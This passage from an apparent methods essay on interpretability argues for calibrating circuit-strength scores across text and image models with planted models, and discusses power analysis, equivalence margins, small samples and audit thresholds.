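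If the calibration fails or doesn't exist, a researcher can still publish both scores and state that they are not on a common scale. Adding "may" to a stronger claim isn't enough. In their pilot study of wording, Joshi and colleagues classified "may encode" as the same kind of claim as "encodes", held with less confidence. They also noticed that "the circuit" implies there is only one, which patching can't establish.

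A significant effect in one model and a non-significant one in the other also don't show that the models differ, since the second test may have had less data. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew such a conclusion, about two effects within a single model, after increasing the number of examples from 11 to 23. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference or ratio itself.

### Objections

This calibration takes a lot of computing, but only claims about size need it. Each InterpBench model took about one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. With the scatter in the invented example and equal slopes of 0.90, a researcher would need about 26 models per group for an 80% chance of passing, or roughly 50 to 420 hours of computing in total. Image models and a second planting method would add to that, and designing the planted task would probably take longer than training the models.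 Calculating statistical power beforehand can also save work. Reblitz-Richardson cancelled one run after finding that no feasible number of examples would settle the question, because the model already refused nearly every request in the test.

**The margins are arbitrary in interpretability**, and the range of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio of slopes may be too wide. Suppose a text model and an image model both have $s = 0.6$, the text slope is 0.90, and the intercepts may differ by 0.05. The margins then allow their scores to differ by nearly 0.19, so a claim based on a gap of 0.15 needs tighter margins. Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own margin. In the invented example, the slopes would fail any margin that requires them to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

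**There are too few models.** This limits how general a claim can be, but researchers can still calibrate because they can make as many planted models as they need. Even if text and image models don't differ, a comparison of three of each has a one in ten chance that every model in one group will score higher than every model in the other. The groups will usually differ in size and training data as well. Reblitz-Richardson downgraded a pattern across three models to a hypothesis for this reason. Researchers can still make claims about the specific models they tested.

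The objection that a tool need only work for its task is right when the task supplies its own measure of success. If a steering vector is meant to make a robot lift a bowl higher, the experimenter can measure the height without comparing internal scores. Lan and colleagues answer that somebody still has to define what working well means and test it under realistic conditions. The objection is also weaker when the score itself guides a decision. Suppose an auditor flags every model that scores at least 0.60 for a dangerous mechanism, a threshold that worked well on text models. Under the invented calibration lines, the auditor would flag text models with a strength of at least 0.64 but miss an image model with a strength of 0.95, which would score 0.58.
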